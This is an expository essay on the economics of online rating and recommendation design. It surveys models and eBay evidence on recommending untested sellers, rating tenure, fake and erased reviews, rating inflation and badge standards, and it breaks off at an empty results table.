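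This policy requires private recommendations. If everyone can see past ratings, the designer can't recommend a seller to one buyer in ten, because the others would notice that the designer had no proof. Buyers would also ignore a first recommendation that came on a predictable date. The designer therefore has to start recommending the seller to everyone at a random time and continue until it finds proof or gives up. Buyers then learn more slowly on average. But if buyers can see only the current rating, the designer can get nearly the same result as with private recommendations by switching the rating on and off at random.

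The designer also has to know how reluctant each buyer is. Che and Hörner report that if buyers' costs are private and evenly spread between 0 and 1, the best policy is to tell the truth. According to the abstract of Hörner's talk *Optimal Design for Social Learning*, telling the truth can also be best if buyers choose when to get their recommendation. Both conditions are common on real platforms, so the case for unsupported recommendations is strongest where a service knows its users well and decides what to show them, as a music service does.

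### Stop counting reviews of established sellers

So far, the set of sellers has been fixed. *Ratings design and Barriers to Entry* (Vellodi, 2026) studies how ratings affect how many sellers enter. In this model, a seller pays to enter without knowing whether it is good. Each seller can serve only a limited number of customers, and prices are fixed. Buyers choose sellers by their ratings, apart from a few who choose at random.

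Under full transparency, buyers go only to firms whose chance of being good is above some cutoff. Those firms sell out and collect reviews quickly, while firms below the cutoff get reviews only from the random customers. Firms would prefer the reverse, because a firm with no sales has nothing to lose from another review and might fill its order book, while a firm that already sells out can only be hurt by one. New firms therefore take a long time to start selling out and can quickly lose that position, so too few enter.

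The best policy in the class that Vellodi considers is to count every review until a firm reaches a certain rating, then ignore all later ones. Vellodi calls this *tenure*. Buyers go only to tenured firms, which sell out for as long as they stay in the market.

In an example using Vellodi's formulas, 30% of entrants are good, and entry costs a tenth of what a firm would earn by selling out forever. Firms discount the future and leave the market at a combined rate of 20% a year. With only random customers, the average scores of good and bad firms take five years to differ by one standard deviation. A firm that sells out gathers reviews ten times as fast. A new firm can then expect to earn a fraction h(0.3)/h(q) of what it would earn by selling out forever, where q is the rating that brings tenure and h(p) = p²/(1 − p). It breaks even on entry when this fraction is 0.1, so q is 0.66.

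Under full transparency, the cutoff would be only 0.45, because firms that could soon lose their position need one that is easier to reach. Buyers' average gain would be no more than 0.45 at better firms either, because those firms would have to turn some buyers away. A firm with a 90% chance of being good would turn away half of them. Tenure raises buyers' average gain from 0.45 to 0.66, even though a third of tenured firms are bad and stay in business.

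The effect in real markets is probably much smaller. In an earlier version of the paper, Vellodi (2019) used Yelp data to estimate that the best policy would raise consumer welfare by roughly 7%, and described the estimate as exploratory.

Tenure also depends on two strong assumptions. The first is that quality never changes and needs no effort, but a real seller whose rating could no longer fall would have little reason to keep testing batteries. The second is that prices are fixed, which is nearly true for free apps. When Vellodi lets prices adjust, new firms can attract their first customers with low or even negative prices, and full transparency becomes the best of these policies. But discounts may cause problems that this model leaves out. *Harvesting Ratings* finds that new sellers who cut prices to collect ratings can worsen the cold-start problem and discourage good sellers from entering.

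Vellodi's policy also differs from Che and Hörner's in who tries new sellers. Che and Hörner's designer sends ordinary buyers to them. Under tenure, all of a new firm's reviews come from people who ignore ratings, so no firm could earn tenure without them.

### When two ratings are enough

Some designers can send only simple messages, because of storage costs, privacy law or the need to be understood. *Dynamic Information Design under Constrained Communication Rules* (Lorecchio and Monte, 2022) studies a designer who has a fixed number of possible ratings and keeps no other record of a seller's past, so the seller's next rating can depend only on the current one and the latest review. The designer wants to maximize sales and doesn't know the seller's quality, which never changes.

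If only sales produce reviews, an optimal design needs only two ratings, which amount to "buy" and "don't buy". The designer learns nothing while buyers stay away, and it has no reason to give buyers more confidence than they need to buy.

Suppose again that 30% of sellers are good, and that reviews are right four times in five. The best system works as follows:

1. After a bad review, the seller loses the "buy" rating with probability 4/7.
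2. A seller rated "don't buy" gets the "buy" rating back with probability 1/7 each period, at random.

Good sellers then have the "buy" rating 56% of the time and bad ones 24% of the time, so exactly half of the sellers with that rating are good. Sales occur in a third of all periods. A designer who knew each seller's quality could raise that share to 60%, as in Ko's market.

| Share of reviews that are correct | Most sales with any number of ratings |
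|---|---|
| 70% or less | 0% |
| 80% | 33% |
| 90% | 50% |
| 99% | 59% |
| 100% | 60% |

Two ratings are the best choice in every row where trade is possible, but they match the persuasion outcome only if some bad result never happens to a good seller. Otherwise they approach it as bad news becomes more conclusive. The strength of good news makes no difference. If quality changes over time, even conclusive bad news isn't enough to reach the persuasion outcome, because a seller rated "don't buy" may have improved since.

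More ratings do help if information arrives without sales. With 80% accuracy, two ratings could then produce sales in 55% of periods, and three could bring the figure close to 60%. They also help a designer who cares about buyers, since buyers gain nothing from the two-rating system above. With enough ratings, their average gain can approach 0.125, compared with 0.3 if the designer knew each seller's quality. (Where the designer does know quality, Hopenhayn and Saeedi (2026), in *Optimal Simple Ratings*, find that two tiers achieve at least half of the welfare gain from full disclosure for many common distributions.)

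Lorecchio and Monte avoid the cold-start problem by assuming that buyers don't know how long the system has been running. A buyer who knew she was the first would see that her "buy" rating was not based on any review, and she would refuse to buy. Their system can replace outside information only where buyers can't tell that a seller is new.

### Buyers who don't know they are testing

The obvious objection to Che and Hörner's policy is that it exposes early buyers to risks that nobody tells them about. When the designer in the phone market can learn both good and bad news and recommends as many unproven sellers as buyers will accept, five in seven of its recommendations are for unproven sellers, and the buyer loses an average of 0.4 on each. In *Do you trust recommendations?* (2018), an interview with the Toulouse School of Economics, Hörner says that some users will get terrible recommendations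 for the benefit of others, and that companies should try to subsidize the users who get them. Navigation apps already make similar recommendations. Kremer and colleagues report that the president of Waze admitted that the app sometimes sent drivers down a road because it had no information about that road.

In the model, buyers know the rule but don't know whether the seller recommended to them is proven. They break even on average because recommendations of proven sellers make up for recommendations of unproven ones. The policy still favors later buyers over earlier ones. In the example with 3.6 months of trials, buyers in those months give up a total gain of 0.13 they would have had under full transparency, and later buyers gain 0.33. A buyer who expects to use the platform for years might accept that trade, but one who buys a single phone in the first month has no reason to.

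The defense fails for buyers who don't understand the rule. Che and Hörner consider a platform where some users follow every recommendation without question. Without outside information, the best policy begins by recommending the new product to everyone. Skeptical users ignore the advice, so the trusting ones provide the first evidence. This maximizes total welfare in the model, but the losses fall on the users least able to avoid them.

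A platform could instead label new sellers and pay people to try them. In the phone market, a discount of 0.4 would be enough to persuade an informed buyer. Kremer and colleagues find that a designer with a limited budget should spend all of it on the second buyer, because early information makes every later recommendation more believable. Che and Hörner doubt that payments work well for films or songs, since a paid user may not watch or listen closely and may write a biased review. This is less of a worry with phones, because buyers will use them anyway.

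*Learning from Online Ratings* (Hui, Klein and Stahl, 2024) estimates that 25 transactions on eBay are enough to predict a seller's type correctly more than 95% of the time, so at most a few dozen buyers bear the risk of trying each new seller.

A platform that can't afford discounts can at least publish what share of its recommendations are for untested sellers, without marking which ones. Che and Hörner suggest that their results could apply to clinical trials, where patients similarly know they are in an experiment but not which treatment they get. The theory already assumes that buyers know the share of untested sellers, so announcing it wouldn't hurt the platform unless it had been relying on buyers who didn't.

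## Allow for missing, inflated and false reviews

So far, we have mostly assumed that reviews are wrong at random and that the designer knows how often. Real records tend to err in the seller's favor, because buyers overlook some defects and don't report others, while sellers pay for praise and get complaints removed. A designer needs to know which of these problems affect its records, because the remedies differ.

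### Lies that nobody catches

Arcaklioglu and Eksin study a platform that scores sellers on honesty. A seller with a bad phone can admit it or describe the phone as good. Each admission raises the score a little, and each detected lie lowers it. Undetected lies and sales of good phones leave the score unchanged.

Suppose a seller lies about half of the bad phones, and the platform detects 30% of lies. Out of 200 bad phones, the record then contains 100 admissions and 30 lies. The score settles at 100/130, or 0.77, although the seller is honest only half the time. For a lying rate u and a detection rate g, the general formula is

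score = (1 − u) / (1 − u + gu).

This gap can increase the seller's sales. Suppose 30% of phones are good, and the seller recommends all of them and half of the bad ones, or 65% of all phones. Buyers who trust the score think the seller recommends only 23% of bad phones, so they give a recommended phone a 65% chance of being good. The true chance is 46%. Buyers differ in how much they would lose from a bad phone, and in the main example the share who buy equals the chance they give the phone of being good. The seller therefore sells 0.65 × 0.65 = 42.25% of all phones if buyers trust the score, but only 0.65 × 0.46 ≈ 30% if they correct for the missing lies. A completely honest seller would also sell 30%, so the whole 41% gain in sales comes from lies that the record missed.

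The formulas in the paper give the seller's best policy at other rates of detection:

| Share of lies detected | Bad phones the seller lies about | Score | Share of phones sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 71% | 0.89 | 0.64 |
| 10% | 63% | 0.85 | 0.55 |
| 30% | 50% | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| 50% | 44% | 0.72 | 0.37 |
| 80% | 38% | 0.67 | 0.32 |

Better detection makes sellers more honest but lowers their scores, so a platform that judged its fraud team by the average score would wrongly conclude that the team was doing harm.

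If the platform knows the detection rate, it can publish a corrected score:

honesty = g × score / (1 − (1 − g) × score).

At a score of 0.77 and a detection rate of 30%, this gives the true figure of 0.5. The platform could estimate g by secretly buying a sample of phones and counting how many of the lies it found were missing from the record. A single estimate may not fit every seller, because if only buyers can discover lies, sellers with fewer sales get caught less often.

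Correcting the score removes the seller's gain from undetected lies, but doesn't always make the seller honest. The seller's best response to corrected scores is to be completely honest if the typical buyer loses more from a bad phone than they gain from a good one, and to lie about every bad phone if the buyer loses less.

Arcaklioglu and Eksin prove that, if the score moves slowly, building up a high score honestly and then telling a run of lies never beats holding the score at one well-chosen level. At any given score, each extra lie brings in a fixed number of sales on average and lowers the score by a fixed amount. A seller who raises the score from 0.6 to 0.9 and then lets it fall back gives up as many sales on the way up as the lies bring in on the way down. The cycle earns only the average of what the seller could have earned by staying at each of the levels it passes through, and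 that can't exceed what the best single level earns.

Cycles pay if switching between honesty and lying has a fixed cost, since the seller then wants to switch rarely. They also pay if demand is seasonal. In simulations where demand rose and fell by half over a cycle of 200 phones, a seller who built up the score before the peak and spent it during the peak gained 5.4%. The gain was 1.3% for a cycle of 400 phones and negligible for 1,000. A platform with a busy holiday season should therefore do its test purchases then, when a high score is the least reliable. (Reputation bubbles also produce cycles, but those depend on what buyers infer from a limited record.)

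### Buyers who stay silent

*(Pro-)Social Learning and Strategic Disclosure* (Bénabou and Vellodi, 2025) cites surveys in which only about 10% of consumers regularly leave reviews. The missing reviews would be worse than average, and those that appear are mostly very good or very bad. Bénabou and Vellodi explain both patterns by assuming that reviewers want to help later buyers.

In their model, three buyers consider the same seller in turn. Each thinks only of herself when deciding whether to buy, but only of later buyers when deciding whether to post a review. Reviews must be truthful, but buyers can stay silent, and some have no chance to post.

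For example, suppose 60% of sellers are good, and buyers again gain 1 from a good seller and lose 1 on a bad one. The first buyer's phone is excellent 50% of the time, mediocre 30% of the time and terrible 20% of the time. An excellent phone raises the chance that the seller is good to 90%, a mediocre one lowers it to 45%, and a terrible one lowers it to 7.5%.

A mediocre phone puts her in a difficult position. If she posts a review, the second buyer will refuse to buy, because he would lose 0.1 on average. But if he did buy and post a review, the third buyer would gain 0.27 on average from what he learned. If he bought and posted nothing, the third buyer would also buy and lose 0.1. With a share α of buyers able to review, the first buyer does best to keep quiet if

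0.27α > 0.1 + 0.1(1 − α),

which means that α is above 54%. She always reports a terrible phone, because the seller is then too unlikely to deserve another chance, and she has no reason to hide an excellent one.

As a result, efforts to collect more reviews can produce fewer. If half of buyers are able to review, all of those who can do so, and the second buyer buys 75% of the time. If the platform makes reviewing easier and raises the share to 60%, some owners of mediocre phones stop posting. Only 42% of first buyers then post a review, and about 71% of those reviews are excellent, although only half of the phones were. The second buyer buys 88% of the time, so uncertain sellers get more trials.

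The second buyer takes the silence into account and lowers his estimate of the chance that the seller is good from 60% to 55%, which is still high enough for him to buy. If more than 87% of buyers could review and every owner of a mediocre phone kept quiet, silence would be a bad enough sign that he would refuse to buy. Bénabou and Vellodi find that, in general, strategic silence leads to the most trials when α is intermediate. Strategic silence disappears when buyers are already nearly sure about the seller, so it should matter more for new sellers than for established ones.

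Smirnov and Starkov (2025), in *Designing Social Learning*, extend this idea to an endless line of buyers who can write whatever they like. If reviewers could commit to a norm, the best one would be to describe very good and very bad experiences accurately and be vague about those in between. Without such a norm, all reviews become vague, and different experiences get the same description. A survey they cite found that only about 10% of people consider reviews "very reliable". In their model, some unreliability is desirable because some vagueness makes buyers as a group better off.

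But reviewers are a poor substitute for a designer. Smirnov and Starkov point out that when a reviewer withholds information, nobody can use it later, whereas a platform can hide a review from the next buyer and still use it later. A platform could therefore ask for a frank private rating alongside the public review and decide for itself when to encourage another trial, as Che and Hörner's designer does.

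It is uncertain whether buyers stay silent mainly out of kindness toward later buyers. They may also fear retaliation or dislike criticizing people. Buyers who stay silent to give a seller another chance should still report the worst phones, while those who fear the seller may not report even these. A platform could check whether buyers who returned a phone as defective also posted a review.

### When nearly every rating is good

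*Reputation Effects with Endogenous Records* (Pei 2023) cites Chris Nosko and Steven Tadelis's finding that 99.3% of eBay reviews were positive, even though a large share of buyers were dissatisfied. This can happen when dissatisfied buyers don't post reviews or when sellers get bad reviews removed.

Another cause is that raters don't want to hurt the people they rate. Apostolos Filippas, John Horton and Joseph Golden described in 2022 how this makes ratings inflate over time. People give above-average marks to be kind, which raises the average, so later raters have to give higher marks to be equally kind.

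Inflation does harm by bringing the ratings of good and bad sellers closer together. If it raised every rating by the same amount, buyers could subtract it. Suppose a careful seller disappoints 2% of buyers and a careless one disappoints 10%. If all satisfied buyers leave positive reviews but only one in ten disappointed buyers complains, the two sellers have 99.8% and 98.9% positive reviews. After 100 sales, the careless seller has only one complaint on average, and the careful seller usually has none. The sellers need 1,000 sales each to get the 2 and 10 complaints that full reporting would have produced in 100.

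Counting silent buyers recovers much of the lost information. Positive reviews as a share of all sales, instead of all reviews, are 98% for the careful seller and 90% for the careless one. If only half of satisfied buyers post, the figures are 49% and 45%, a smaller difference but still much larger than with the share of reviews. This measure is biased against kinds of product that attract fewer reviews whatever their quality, so a platform should compare sellers only with others who sell similar things.

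Platforms can also change the question or the rating scale, and some have tried this in field experiments. But showing more decimals, as Airbnb began to do in 2019, will help little if guests give five stars out of kindness, because the platform never learns what they really thought.

### Reviews that sellers pay for

In 2018, the *Washington Post* ran detection software on Amazon reviews and found that in several categories more than half looked suspicious, from 51% for Bluetooth headphones to 67% for testosterone boosters. *Controlling Fake Reviews* (Yasui, 2021) describes how sellers obtain such reviews. A seller uses Facebook to offer full refunds to people who buy the product and praise it. Amazon records a genuine purchase, so the review counts toward the star rating.

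In Yasui's model, a seller who refunds a fake reviewer's purchase loses only the platform's fee, because the rest of the money comes back as revenue from the sale. The fee rises with the price, and the price rises with the seller's reputation, so fake reviews are cheapest for sellers with poor ratings. Among sellers with the same rating, the better ones buy more fake reviews. A higher rating today makes later fake reviews more expensive, but this matters less to good sellers because their genuine reviews will keep their ratings up.

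Buyers who understand how sellers fake reviews can learn more from a rating that includes the fakes than from one without them. Suppose two sellers with the same current rating differ in quality by 1 point, and the better one buys enough extra fakes to widen the gap between their new reviews to 1.25 points. If the random noise in reviews stays the same, each review is as informative as 1.25² ≈ 1.56 reviews were before. A strict filter would remove this extra information along with the fakes.

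Buyers who take ratings at face value are worse off because fake reviews make every seller look better than they are. A stricter filter generally reduces this error, so the platform has to choose between the two groups of buyers.

Yasui finds that the platform should give old reviews more weight than it would if there were no fakes. A seller buys more fakes when its rating drops and fewer when the rating rises, so the rating reverses both changes too quickly. This makes it respond too strongly to recent events.

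The case for leniency depends on good sellers buying more fake reviews than bad sellers with the same rating. Yasui cites an earlier model by Dina Mayzlin, in which sellers promote themselves only once and the worse ones do it more. Good sellers usually have good ratings already and so have less need of fakes, which means a raw count could show bad sellers buying more even if Yasui were right. Since many buyers probably take ratings at face value, a platform that doesn't know which sellers buy fakes should filter out fake reviews.

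A platform can put a warning on suspected fake reviews instead of deleting them. A 2020 study by Uttara Ananthakrishnan and colleagues, which Yasui cites, found that people trusted a platform more if it displayed suspected fakes with a warning than if it deleted them. Buyers can also see from the warning which seller paid for praise.

### Sellers who erase bad reviews

A seller can also bribe a dissatisfied buyer to delete a review, or threaten to sue for defamation. This often costs less than providing good service, because the buyer has already borne the loss and may delete the review for a small gift card. Pei shows that a reputation can lose almost all its value when reviews are cheap to erase.

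In the model, honest sellers always provide good quality and never erase reviews. Opportunists choose their quality before each sale and can erase the review afterward. Buyers see the remaining reviews but don't know how many are missing or how long the seller has been in business. If opportunists erase all their bad reviews, every seller's record contains only good ones, and honest sellers can stand out only by having more of them.

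Suppose a trusted seller earns 1.5 per sale and a distrusted one earns nothing. Distrustful buyers still buy a basic version, so reviews keep coming in. Good quality costs 0.5, erasing a bad review costs 0.1, and δ is 0.99. An opportunist who cheats and erases the review saves 0.4 compared with providing good quality, and leaves the record unchanged. To make good quality worthwhile, one more good review must raise the seller's average income from then on by at least 0.004 per sale. Income can never exceed 1.4, which is what a fully trusted seller earns by cheating and erasing every time. That leaves room for about 350 such increases, so an opportunist will never collect more good reviews than that.

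Now suppose 90% of sellers are honest and stay in business for 10,000 sales on average. Only about 3% of the honest ones have fewer than 350 reviews at any time. If all the opportunists hid among them, less than a quarter of sellers with short records would be honest, and buyers would trust hardly any of them. For buyers to trust short records, some opportunists must let a bad review stand and give themselves away. They will do this only if hiding also earns them almost nothing. Pei proves that an opportunist's average income approaches zero as sellers' careers get longer, even if nearly all sellers are honest. New honest sellers suffer too, because they look like opportunists until they have a long record. A 2024 draft contains the same result about the opportunist's income.

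Showing less of the record helps only if honest sellers are common enough. In the example, if the platform hid the number of reviews, all sellers would look alike. Buyers who needed a 50% chance of good quality would then trust everyone and be cheated 10% of the time. If fewer than half of sellers were honest, hiding the number or shortening honest sellers' records in any other way would leave opportunists with almost nothing.

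A better remedy is to show what the seller tried to hide. Pei's result holds only if buyers know neither the seller's age nor the number of erased reviews. A seller with 300 good reviews looks very different if buyers can also see that the seller has made 10,000 sales. The seller can attribute that gap to buyers who never left a review, so the platform should also publish the number of reviews that buyers posted and later withdrew. Airbnb uses the same information when it denies its badge to hosts with high review removal rates.

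The platform can also make reviews harder to erase, for example by not letting buyers withdraw them after a few days. The effect depends on how much erasing reviews costs the seller compared with providing good service. In *Censorship and reputation*, Hauser shows that when firms can suppress bad news cheaply compared with investing in quality, reputation no longer gives them a reason to invest, however good it was at the start. Adding good reviews can do similar damage. In *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records*, Pei finds that when people meet at random and can add to or erase from their records, those with long enough careers almost never cooperate.

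### Platforms that prefer generous ratings

All these remedies assume that the platform wants an accurate record, but it earns commissions and so has a reason to be lenient. *The Evolution of Trust under Institutional Moral Hazard* (Chiba-Okabe and Plotkin, 2025) examines how far such a platform would inflate its ratings.

In this model, good sellers deliver and bad sellers take the money without delivering. The platform labels each seller "good" or "bad", and buyers know how often the labels are wrong. Sellers gradually imitate whichever type earns more. If nearly all sellers were good, buyers would ignore the labels, and bad sellers would multiply because they earn more per sale. If too few were good, buyers would buy only from sellers labeled good, and good sellers get that label more often. The market settles where buyers are just willing to buy from a seller labeled bad.

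Suppose a sale by a good seller is worth 0.8 to each side, while in a sale by a bad seller, the seller gains 1 and the buyer loses 1. The commission is 0.45, and the platform recognizes 80% of good sellers. The table shows the effect of giving more bad sellers a good label. It has two columns for sales because buyers are indifferent about whether to buy from sellers labeled bad, so total sales depend on an extra assumption about how many buyers do.

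| Bad sellers labeled good | Sellers who are good | Sales per visit if half of indifferent buyers buy | Sales per visit if good and bad sellers earn the same | Buyers' average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 86% | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.55 |
| 10% | 85% | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| 30% | 81% | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.47 |
| 50% | 76% | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.36 |

Chiba-Okabe and Plotkin assume that half of the indifferent buyers buy. Labeling half of the bad sellers as good then raises the platform's sales by about 2% and reduces buyers' gain by a third. They conclude that a platform may pay to make its ratings less accurate. Good sellers leave if the labels no longer favor them enough, which limits how many bad sellers the platform can mislabel. In the example, trade collapses if the platform gives good labels to more than 51% of bad sellers.

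The conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that exactly half of indifferent buyers buy. The mix of sellers can stay constant only if both types earn the same on average, and under this assumption they usually don't. If the share who buy adjusts until earnings are equal, mislabeling reduces sales from 0.87 to 0.73. The model is therefore weak evidence that platforms gain from inflation in the long run. The short-run temptation to inflate doesn't depend on this assumption, because labeling more sellers good increases sales until the sellers react.

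A platform that can set its own commission has a stronger reason to label sellers accurately. A high commission takes a larger share of a good seller's profit than of a bad seller's, so good sellers need more accurate labels to survive. If the commission in the example rose to 0.7, trade would collapse once the platform mislabeled 27% of bad sellers. Buyers may therefore get better ratings from a dominant platform that charges high fees, although sellers pay for them.

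Regulators could also make the platform give up its commission whenever a seller fails to deliver. In the example, sales by good sellers fall as mislabeling rises, whatever one assumes about indifferent buyers, so the platform would then lose money by inflating its ratings.

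## Test a rating design in real and experimental markets

In Chiba-Okabe and Plotkin's model, lenient labels raise or lower sales depending on how many indifferent buyers buy. We can't derive that number from theory, but a platform can change its ratings and observe the effects. It should track sales, buyers' satisfaction, the effort of existing sellers, and which sellers enter and leave, because a change can improve one of these and harm another.

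Ratings alone are a poor measure of whether a new rating system works, because the system changes how buyers rate as well as how sellers behave. Outcomes that are measured the same way before and after the change are better. Economists studying eBay have used disputes, positive reviews as a share of all sales, and whether buyers buy again.

### Better behavior or a better mix of sellers

Service can improve because sellers take more care (less moral hazard) or because careless sellers lose business to careful ones (less adverse selection). Hui, Saeedi and Sundaresan (2018), in *Adverse Selection or Moral Hazard, An Empirical Study*, separate the two with a short calculation. The share of sales that go wrong in a market is the sum, over all sellers, of

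seller's share of sales × seller's rate of bad sales.

Changing only the rates gives the effect of behavior, and changing only the shares gives the effect of selection. Their example has two sellers:

| | Seller A: share of sales, bad sales | Seller B: share of sales, bad sales | Bad sales in the market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 40%, 10% | 60%, 5% | 7.0% |
| After | 20%, 10% | 80%, 1% | 2.8% |
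| Old shares, new rates | 40%, 10% | 60%, 1% | 4.6% |
| New shares, old rates | 20%, 10% | 80%, 5% | 6.0% |

Bad sales fell by 4.2 points. If we hold sellers' shares of sales at their old levels, better behavior explains 2.4 points, which leaves 1.8 points, or 43% of the improvement, for selection. If we instead hold each seller's rate of bad sales at its old level, the change in shares explains 1 point, or 24%. The two estimates of selection differ by 0.8 points because seller B both improved and grew. The first method counts that combined effect as selection and the second counts it as better behavior, so it makes sense to report both.

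The method assumes that every seller would otherwise have kept the same size and quality. This is a strong assumption, since careless sellers often lose business anyway.

### When eBay stopped sellers from retaliating

Until 2008, buyers and sellers on eBay rated each other, and some sellers used their ratings to punish complaints. Hui and colleagues found that when a buyer rated first and gave a negative or neutral rating, the seller gave one back 37% of the time, compared with 0.04% after a positive rating. In May 2008, eBay limited sellers to giving buyers positive ratings.

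Klein, Lambertz and Stahl (2016), in *Market Transparency, Adverse Selection, and Moral Hazard*, measured the reform's effect using a second set of ratings that eBay did not change. Since 2007, buyers had been able to give anonymous star ratings, which sellers saw only as averages. Klein and colleagues followed about 15,000 users who had been selling in five categories, from laptops to wine, and compared each seller's star ratings before and after the reform.

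The average rose from 4.71 to 4.76, an increase equal to the gap between roughly the 40th and 60th percentiles of sellers before the reform. Sellers who started below the median improved by 0.09, almost three times as much as those above it.

The ordinary ratings, however, got worse at first. Among users who mainly sold, the share of positive ratings immediately dropped by about 0.7 percentage points, probably because buyers could now report poor service they had already received. A platform that checked only these ratings in the first month would have concluded that the reform had made service worse.

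Sellers did not leave faster after the reform. About 1.2% had been leaving each month, and the estimated change was 0.04 percentage points. Klein and colleagues therefore conclude that the improvement came from sellers behaving better. They also read 470 negative comments from before the reform, and 43% mentioned poor communication, which a seller can fix with little effort.

Hui and colleagues studied the same reform and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They used eBay's own records of electronics sales from July 2007 to July 2009. Negative ratings fell by 50%, low star ratings by 19% and disputes by 17%. They attributed 49% to 77% of the improvement to selection, depending on the measure of quality and the method.

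The two teams disagree partly because Klein and colleagues chose sellers who were already active a year before the reform, and such sellers are less likely to quit than newcomers. Hui and colleagues also define selection more broadly, counting sellers who shrink as well as those who leave. Before the reform, each act of retaliation predicted 18 fewer sales by that seller over the next six months, compared with more than 70 fewer afterwards. When Hui and colleagues applied their calculation to Klein's data, selection still accounted for 48% to 58% of the improvement.

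In the same data, however, Klein and colleagues found no clear fall in the number of ratings that poorly rated sellers received, which suggests that these sellers kept selling about as much as before. Hui and colleagues' estimate of the rise in exit is either 1.6% or 16.5%, depending on how long a seller must be inactive to count as gone. Their calculation may also include turnover that would have happened without the reform. When they tried to allow for this by projecting each seller's earlier trends, selection accounted for at least 61%. But neither team had a comparable market where the rules stayed the same.

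The firmest finding is that the same sellers gave better service once buyers could complain safely, which fits the models in which more accurate reviews support more honesty. The chance that a buyer made no further purchase within six months also fell by about 5 percentage points. One drawback was that buyers left feedback on 62% of sales instead of 68%, perhaps because sellers no longer withheld praise until buyers had praised them.

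### A badge that is harder to earn

In September 2009, eBay replaced its Powerseller badge with a stricter one called Top Rated Seller. Besides meeting the old conditions, sellers now had to keep both low star ratings and disputes below 0.5% of their sales, or below two cases. The share of sellers with a badge fell from about 10% to 4%.

eBay applied the new rules everywhere at once, but their effect varied across its roughly 400 product categories. In some, fewer than 10% of badge holders failed the new test, and in others about half did. Hui, Saeedi and colleagues (2019), in *Raising the Bar*, compared what happened in the harder-hit categories with what happened in the rest. This removes the influence of anything that affected the whole site equally, such as the state of the economy, which the studies of the 2008 reform could not do.

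The model predicts that sellers who keep the badge under the stricter standard can charge more, because the badge now marks a better group. Sellers who never had a badge should also gain, because the group without badges now includes decent sellers who just missed the new standard. Those decent sellers are worse off, so more sellers should enter at the top and bottom of the quality range and fewer in the middle.

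Prices moved as the model predicts. Over three months, relative to the average price of the same product, prices rose by about 5% for sellers who kept their badge and 3% for sellers who never had one, and fell by about 1% for sellers who lost theirs.

The results on entry are weaker. For each extra 10% of badge holders who failed the new test, a category gained 1.2% more new sellers in the first three months, but the effect was gone by the second half of the year. The improvement in new sellers' quality lasted. The share of their sales that drew a positive review rose by 0.6 percentage points at first and was still 0.4 points higher later. In this 2019 draft, quality clearly rose among the best fifth of new sellers, while the fall at the bottom of the range was too small to distinguish from chance. According to AEA's *Market design and third-party certificates* (2023), the published version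 reports more entry at both ends of the range.

The stricter badge had little effect on how hard most existing sellers worked. In the first three months, only sellers who lost the badge and then regained it clearly improved. Sellers who kept it throughout also improved later in the year. In Xiao's pass/fail model, too, a standard motivates only the sellers who can reach it. Of the entrants, 87% were existing eBay sellers who had moved in from another category, so the better quality among entrants probably came more from who entered than from extra effort.

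Hui and colleagues used auctions to estimate buyers' gains, because the winner's highest bid shows roughly what the item was worth to them. The gap between that bid and the price grew by about 2% on average, and by more in categories with many bad transactions. Hui told the AEA that a ride-hailing company might do better to lower its standard, because passengers don't need an outstanding driver.

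Besides informing buyers, the new badge brought sellers a 20% discount on eBay's fees and a higher place in search results, which may explain some of the price and entry effects. But other evidence suggests that scarcity matters. Using data from eBay's British site, Elfenbein and colleagues (2015) found that the badge helped sellers more in categories where few others had it, and helped sellers with short records most.

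eBay changed the badge again in 2016, replacing most of the criteria based on buyers' reports with direct measures of what sellers do, such as fast shipping. *Designing Quality Certificates* describes the trade-off. Buyers' reports are closer to what buyers care about, but they also depend on luck, which can discourage effort. Sellers then improved on the measures that the new badge counted, as the theory would suggest for tasks that sellers fully control. Sales also became more concentrated among large sellers.

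### Ratings that restart with every update

Best and Quigley's review aggregator restarts its count on a schedule that sellers can't change. On Apple's App Store, developers used to trigger the restart themselves, because for nearly a decade each update to an app erased its displayed average rating. Platform Papers' *Platform design can stifle innovation* gives two reasons for this policy. It made the rating describe the current version, and it gave developers of poor apps another chance.

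If each update resets an app's average rating, a developer with an average of 4.8 would lose it by fixing a bug, while one with an average of 2.5 would be glad to start again. Leyden (2025), in *Platform Design and Innovation Incentives*, used an unexpected change in Apple's system to measure the effect. The resets had discouraged developers from updating their apps, and developers who relied more on ratings responded more strongly. An earlier version of the paper reports fewer updates to high-quality products. Leyden also found some evidence that developers did less work overall, rather than packing the same work into fewer releases.

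The number of updates is a rough measure of effort, since one good update may be worth ten small ones. Still, the result is a clear reason not to erase a good reputation in response to behavior the platform wants to encourage. It is less informative about resets on a fixed date, because a developer can't avoid those by leaving an app alone.

### New words for the rating levels

When nearly everyone gets five stars, a platform can try a different question. Garg and Johari (2018), in *Designing Informative Rating Systems for Online Platforms*, report a randomized trial on a large site where clients hire freelancers. For 90 days, clients who finished a job saw one of six versions of an extra, optional question. In one version, clients answered with a number from 0 to 5. In another, they answered the same question by choosing from "Terrible", "Mediocre", "Good", "Great", "Phenomenal" and "Best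 possible freelancer!" In others, they compared the freelancer with their expectations or with people they had hired before.

With numbers, 80.6% of freelancers got the top rating, compared with fewer than 35.8% in every version that used words. Two randomly chosen ratings would both be the top one about 65% of the time with numbers, but at most 13% of the time with words. The new ratings also did not rise during the trial, whereas the average had risen by about 0.3 stars over a similar period after the same site introduced an earlier numeric system.

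The trial suggests that clients give top marks partly because they think five stars means "acceptable". If they were only being kind, they could have chosen equally generous words. But the question was private, and clients might choose more generous words if freelancers could see the answers. A wider spread of ratings is also useful only if it reflects quality rather than differences in how clients understand "phenomenal". The trial also doesn't show whether the new wording would make freelancers work harder or help clients choose better. A platform would have to test that separately.

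### When buyers want different things

Nearly all the models so far assume that buyers agree on what a good product is. In *Beyond the Stars*, Bohren, Hakimov and Santos-Pinto (2026) tested what ratings do when buyers disagree. They registered their plan before collecting data and recruited 2,279 people online. Each participant got £2.50 and could either keep it and do a simple counting task, or pay £1.70 to take one of two quizzes, which paid £0.45 per correct answer.

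In some markets, one quiz was easier for everyone, while in others one quiz suited people over 50 and the other suited people under 30. In advance tests, each age group earned about £4 on the quiz that suited it and £2.40 on the other. The markets with ratings had 30 participants each, half young and half old, who arrived one at a time and could see earlier participants' ratings. The researchers ran 14 separate markets for each rating design.

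The table compares the last 15 participants in each market with people who saw no ratings. (The recommendation row covers everyone who got one, since those participants did not form a sequence.)

| Tastes | What participants saw | Change in average earnings | Change in share of quiz takers who chose the better quiz for them |
|---|---|---|---|
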